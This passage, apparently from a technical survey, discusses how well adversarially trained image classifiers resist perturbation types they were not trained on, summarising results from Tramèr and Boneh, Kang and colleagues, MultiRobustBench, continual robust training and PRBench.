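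The averages also include many old and weak defences. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the l-infinity budget average 93.65% clean accuracy, about two points below typical figures for ordinary WideResNets. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding group averages 74.87%, compared with 80.75% for an ordinary 28-10 network.

On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 robust networks used no additional training data, so extra images explain little of the progress. The average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. Some of this increase came from newer designs that are also more accurate after ordinary training. Each of the 30 robust networks has an exactly matching network with ordinary training, and on average the robust networks are still 8.5 points less accurate than their matches.

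## How PGD-trained models fare against perturbations they were not trained on

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks withstand AutoAttack on almost three quarters of test images, as long as no colour value changes by more than 8/255. But an attacker could also rotate a picture, bend it slightly, tint it or change a few pixels completely. PGD training gives some protection against such changes, but usually much less than against the kind used in training, and sometimes none.

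### From l-infinity to l1 and rotations

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained new networks with the architectures that Mądry and colleagues had used for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained some networks on one kind of perturbation and others on several, then attacked each network with every kind.

One kind of perturbation was limited by its l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. With the CIFAR-10 budget of 2000/255, an attacker could change eight colour values by 250 each on the 0 to 255 scale and leave the other 3,064 unchanged. The l-infinity budget was 4/255, half the usual size. In the table, "either" means that the attacker can use whichever of the two attacks works better on each image.

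| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | l-infinity | l1 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Average of both | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Worst of both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The network trained against l-infinity perturbations lost more than three quarters of its robust accuracy when attacked with l1 perturbations, while the l1-trained network lost much less under l-infinity attack.

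Rotations of up to 30 degrees, combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels, lowered the l-infinity network's accuracy even more. Its accuracy under this attack, inferred from published averages, was about 9%, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network. A network trained on rotations and shifts instead had 0.0% accuracy against l-infinity changes.

On MNIST, a network trained with an l-infinity budget of 0.3 kept 91.1% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, but only 12.1% under l1 and 11.3% under l2 attacks. An ordinary network kept 12.4% under l1 and 8.5% under l2 attacks, so the training hardly helped against either. If PGD had been the only attack used, the measured l2 accuracy would have been 78.1%, because of the same gradient masking that had inflated the measured l2 robustness of the public MNIST network.

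### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that this conflict can be unavoidable, using a toy problem that Tsipras and colleagues had used to study clean and robust accuracy. The label in this problem is either +1 or −1. One strong input matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak inputs are reliable only on average.

An l-infinity attacker who can change each input by up to 0.06 can make the weak inputs look as if they came from the opposite label, but cannot reverse the strong one. An l1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong input but cannot shift all the weak ones, because changing 10,000 inputs by 0.06 each requires a total change of 600.

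| Classifier | Accuracy under l-infinity | Accuracy under l1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong input | 95% | 0% |
| Uses only the average of the weak inputs | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A more complicated classifier cannot avoid this conflict, because the two attacks can make examples with opposite labels look alike. After the l-infinity attack, an example labelled +1 has a strong input that still points to +1 and weak inputs that now point to −1. An example labelled −1 shows the same pattern after the l1 attack reverses its strong input.

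The two altered examples follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, although their correct labels are opposite. Every correct answer against one attack therefore corresponds to a wrong answer against the other. The same argument works with the labels swapped, so the two accuracies add to 100%. Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower this total, so average robust accuracy is at most 50%, which a classifier could reach by always answering +1.

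Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for l-infinity changes and rotations. If the inputs form a grid, a small shift can hide the strong input among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores every position the strong input could move to becomes vulnerable to l-infinity changes again.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, whose real images are far more complicated than the toy problem's data. The network trained on the worse of the two attacks averaged 64.1% accuracy across them, above the toy problem's limit of 50%.

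### Training on several attacks at once

To train on several kinds of perturbation, Tramèr and Boneh ran every attack on each training image. The "worst" strategy trains only on the altered image with the highest loss, and the "average" strategy trains on all of them. Both need a separate search for each attack, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the worst-attack strategy reached 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either the l-infinity or the l1 norm. Networks specialised for one norm reached 71.0% under l-infinity and 66.2% under l1. A single network that matched both could have reached up to 66.2% against the same attacker, so handling both norms lowered accuracy by about five points. The worst-attack strategy's 1.7-point lead over the average strategy is less certain, because the test used only 1,000 images.

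The loss of accuracy was much larger on MNIST, where the best network reached 52.4% when the attacker could choose among three norms, compared with a possible 71.8%. This was partly because the network learned brightness thresholds like those of the public MNIST network, which masked the gradients that l1 and l2 attacks use. PGD therefore found too few damaging images to train on. Gradient-free attacks could find more of them but would make training far slower.

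An attacker can also combine two kinds of perturbation, for example by using half the rotation budget and half the l-infinity budget. This attack lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on the CIFAR-10 network trained against both, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on the corresponding MNIST network.

Mixing l-infinity and l1 changes was less effective, lowering accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. A linear model helps explain why. If one full-budget attack can shift the score by 4 and the other by 6, half of each shifts it by 5, less than the second attack achieves alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to rotations, because they move the inputs around instead of adding to them.

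### Fog, snow and warped images

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on attacks their developers might not have expected. It used 100 ImageNet classes and six attacks: l1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Each attack searches for the most damaging version of its effect. Random fog or snow hardly affected the classifiers, but the optimised versions caused confident errors, even when the snowflakes were fainter. Accuracy under ordinary weather effects is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in the worst case.

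For each attack, a network's score is its total accuracy at six strengths as a percentage of the total for networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as those trained on the attack. The "unforeseen" column below gives the average score over the six attacks. Budgets are on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
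| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| l-infinity 8 and l2 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Training with a small l-infinity budget tripled the score against unforeseen attacks. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 improved the l-infinity score but lowered the unforeseen one, so a team that measured only l-infinity robustness would have chosen the network that did worse against unforeseen attacks. The decline began above 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so it is not a reason to avoid training at that budget.

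Training with l2 changes gave better general protection, and adding l-infinity changes to it doubled the computation for almost no gain. Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no adversarial examples. It raised the unforeseen score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2. This is far less protection than adversarial training gives, but AugMix also slightly improved clean accuracy.

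### Sixteen models and 180 attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) built *MultiRobustBench*, a leaderboard for comparing defences against multiple types of attack. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types at 20 strengths each. The types were l1, l2 and l-infinity changes, colour shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, two kinds of change to the JPEG encoding, and changes limited by LPIPS. LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares a trained network's internal values for two images, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than the usual norms do.

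The score for each attack is a ratio:

score = 100 × accuracy of the tested network / accuracy of a small network trained on that attack

If the tested network keeps 30% accuracy and the specialised one keeps 50%, the score is 60. The average-case ranking uses the mean over all 180 attacks and the unmodified images, and the worst-case ranking uses the lowest score.

| Ranking | Training | Clean | Score |
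|---|---|---|---|
| Average, first | l1, l2 and l-infinity, extra images | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average, second | l2, generated images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Worst case, first | LPIPS with an added penalty | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case, second | LPIPS | 71.58% | 3.04 |

A public l2-trained model from RobustBench ranks second in the average ranking. A matching network from the same developers, trained with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, ranks seventh. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that l2 training protects better against other attacks.

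The two rankings differ because a network can have a high average score and still fail completely against one type of attack. Suppose one network scores 80 on eight types of attack and 0 on the ninth, while another scores 40 on all nine. The first averages 71, but its worst-case score is 0, compared with 40 for the second. Networks in the benchmark often scored lowest on elastic warping, where none averaged more than 38.48. When Dai and colleagues followed LPIPS training over 200 epochs, the average score generally rose while the worst-case score fell, because robustness to elastic warping declined. Adding elastic attacks to the training hardly changed this.

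A worst-case score of 3.30 means that accuracy fell to 3.3% or less on at least one attack, since the specialised network cannot exceed 100%. A network that gave every image the same one of the ten labels would be right 10% of the time and win the worst-case ranking, so small differences between the top scores mean little. The strongest l-infinity attacks used a budget of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. The result shows that no network was robust across the whole range of attacks, but not that they all fail at the budgets they were trained for.

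Some of the methods that raised l-infinity records did not help in this wider test. Training on a million generated images improved the average score but did not reliably improve the worst-case score. For networks trained with LPIPS, the extra images even reduced robustness to colour shifts and one kind of spatial distortion. Larger residual networks generally scored lower than smaller ones. In the AUTO-ART preprint, Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models, which suggests the problem persisted in 2026.

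### Training on perceptual distance

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the l-infinity budget with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of image similarity, so the training attack can use any mixture of changes that stays within that limit. According to Dai and colleagues, networks trained this way gained some robustness to norm-bounded changes, colour shifts and spatial distortions they had not been trained on. They had the best worst-case scores in MultiRobustBench, but their accuracy on clean images was only about 72%.

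The method depends on how well its distance measure, LPIPS, works. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to new attacks, describes later work that found weaknesses in LPIPS and proposed a more robust version. It also notes that most research on unforeseen attacks still concerns changes that people can hardly see, although real attackers may use visible ones. Researchers know little about which other attacks a defence will resist if it resists a particular one.

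### Updating a model when a new attack appears

A defender could update the network whenever researchers publish a new attack, instead of preparing for every attack in advance. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) started with 100 epochs of PGD training, then trained for 10 more on each new attack. The defender can tolerate lower robustness for a limited time after an attack appears, but must then recover it without losing robustness to earlier attacks.

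Simply training on the newest attack makes the network lose some of its earlier robustness. They therefore added a penalty to the loss:

λ · average of [ max over x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ]

Here f gives the raw class scores, x′ is any permitted altered version of the image x, and λ weights the penalty. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES but measures the Euclidean distance between scores instead of the divergence between probabilities.

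The penalty might help because, if neither of two attacks can change the scores much, the network's losses under them must be similar. Dai and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between these losses that grows with the sum of the largest score change under each attack. But the defender cannot measure the new attack's part of this sum before that attack appears, so the bound does not guarantee protection in advance.

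In their tests, the penalty raised accuracy against the worst of l2, spatial and colour attacks by 5.48 percentage points. A version with random noise used less computation and improved robustness to new attacks after the initial training, but the adversarial version was needed to preserve robustness during the updates. Similar penalties have masked gradients in adversarial logit pairing and at some settings of TRADES, so such gains also need testing with gradient-free attacks.

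### Measuring random failures instead of the worst one

Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a network still classifies an image correctly after a random change:

PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for random δ

In this formula, f(x + δ) is the predicted label. The result depends on how δ is drawn, for example uniformly from all perturbations within the budget.

Probabilistic robustness can be very different from robustness to the worst change. In the linear model described at the start, the image kept its label after a typical random change but not after the worst one. Its probabilistic robustness is therefore almost 100%, even though an adversarial example exists.

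*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods for robustness to random and worst-case changes, using 229 networks and seven datasets. Some methods replace the worst-case loss in adversarial training with a statistic over random changes, such as the average loss or the average of the highest few per cent of losses. In most cases, adversarial training gave better results on both kinds of change. The methods designed for random changes had higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test results, but did not give comparable protection against attacks.

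Probabilistic robustness suits a camera with random sensor noise, where a failure in one in a million cases may be acceptable. It is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can search for that one case.

### Is small-norm robustness still worth studying?

Kang and colleagues argue that research on small-norm changes has moved away from real threats. Attackers have put patches on stop signs and fooled face recognition by wearing altered glasses frames. Online advertisers change their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on older ones. They have no reason to keep the change to each pixel within 8/255. A high l-infinity score can also be misleading, as when training with a larger perturbation budget improved that score but weakened the network against other attacks.

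Defenders of the small-norm problem value its precision, because anyone can check whether a perturbation stays within the budget and a proof can cover every permitted change. With fog or snow, someone has to decide how much can cover an object before the correct label becomes unclear. The wider tests still rely on numerical limits. For example, Kang and colleagues' JPEG attack runs PGD within an l-infinity budget, but applies it to the image's encoding instead of its pixels.

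The small-norm problem also remains unsolved, since the best of the CIFAR-10 networks described above misclassifies more than a quarter of images under AutoAttack. Tramèr and Boneh consider it "somewhat unfair" to say that the 2017 MNIST network overfitted to l-infinity changes, because it did what it was trained to do.

The evidence supports small-norm training as one useful part of a defence. In Kang and colleagues' tests, training with a modest perturbation budget also improved robustness to unforeseen attacks. But the evidence does not support using an l-infinity ranking to choose a network for a setting where attackers can rotate objects or cover parts of them. That choice requires tests with rotated and partly covered objects, even if the results are less precise.
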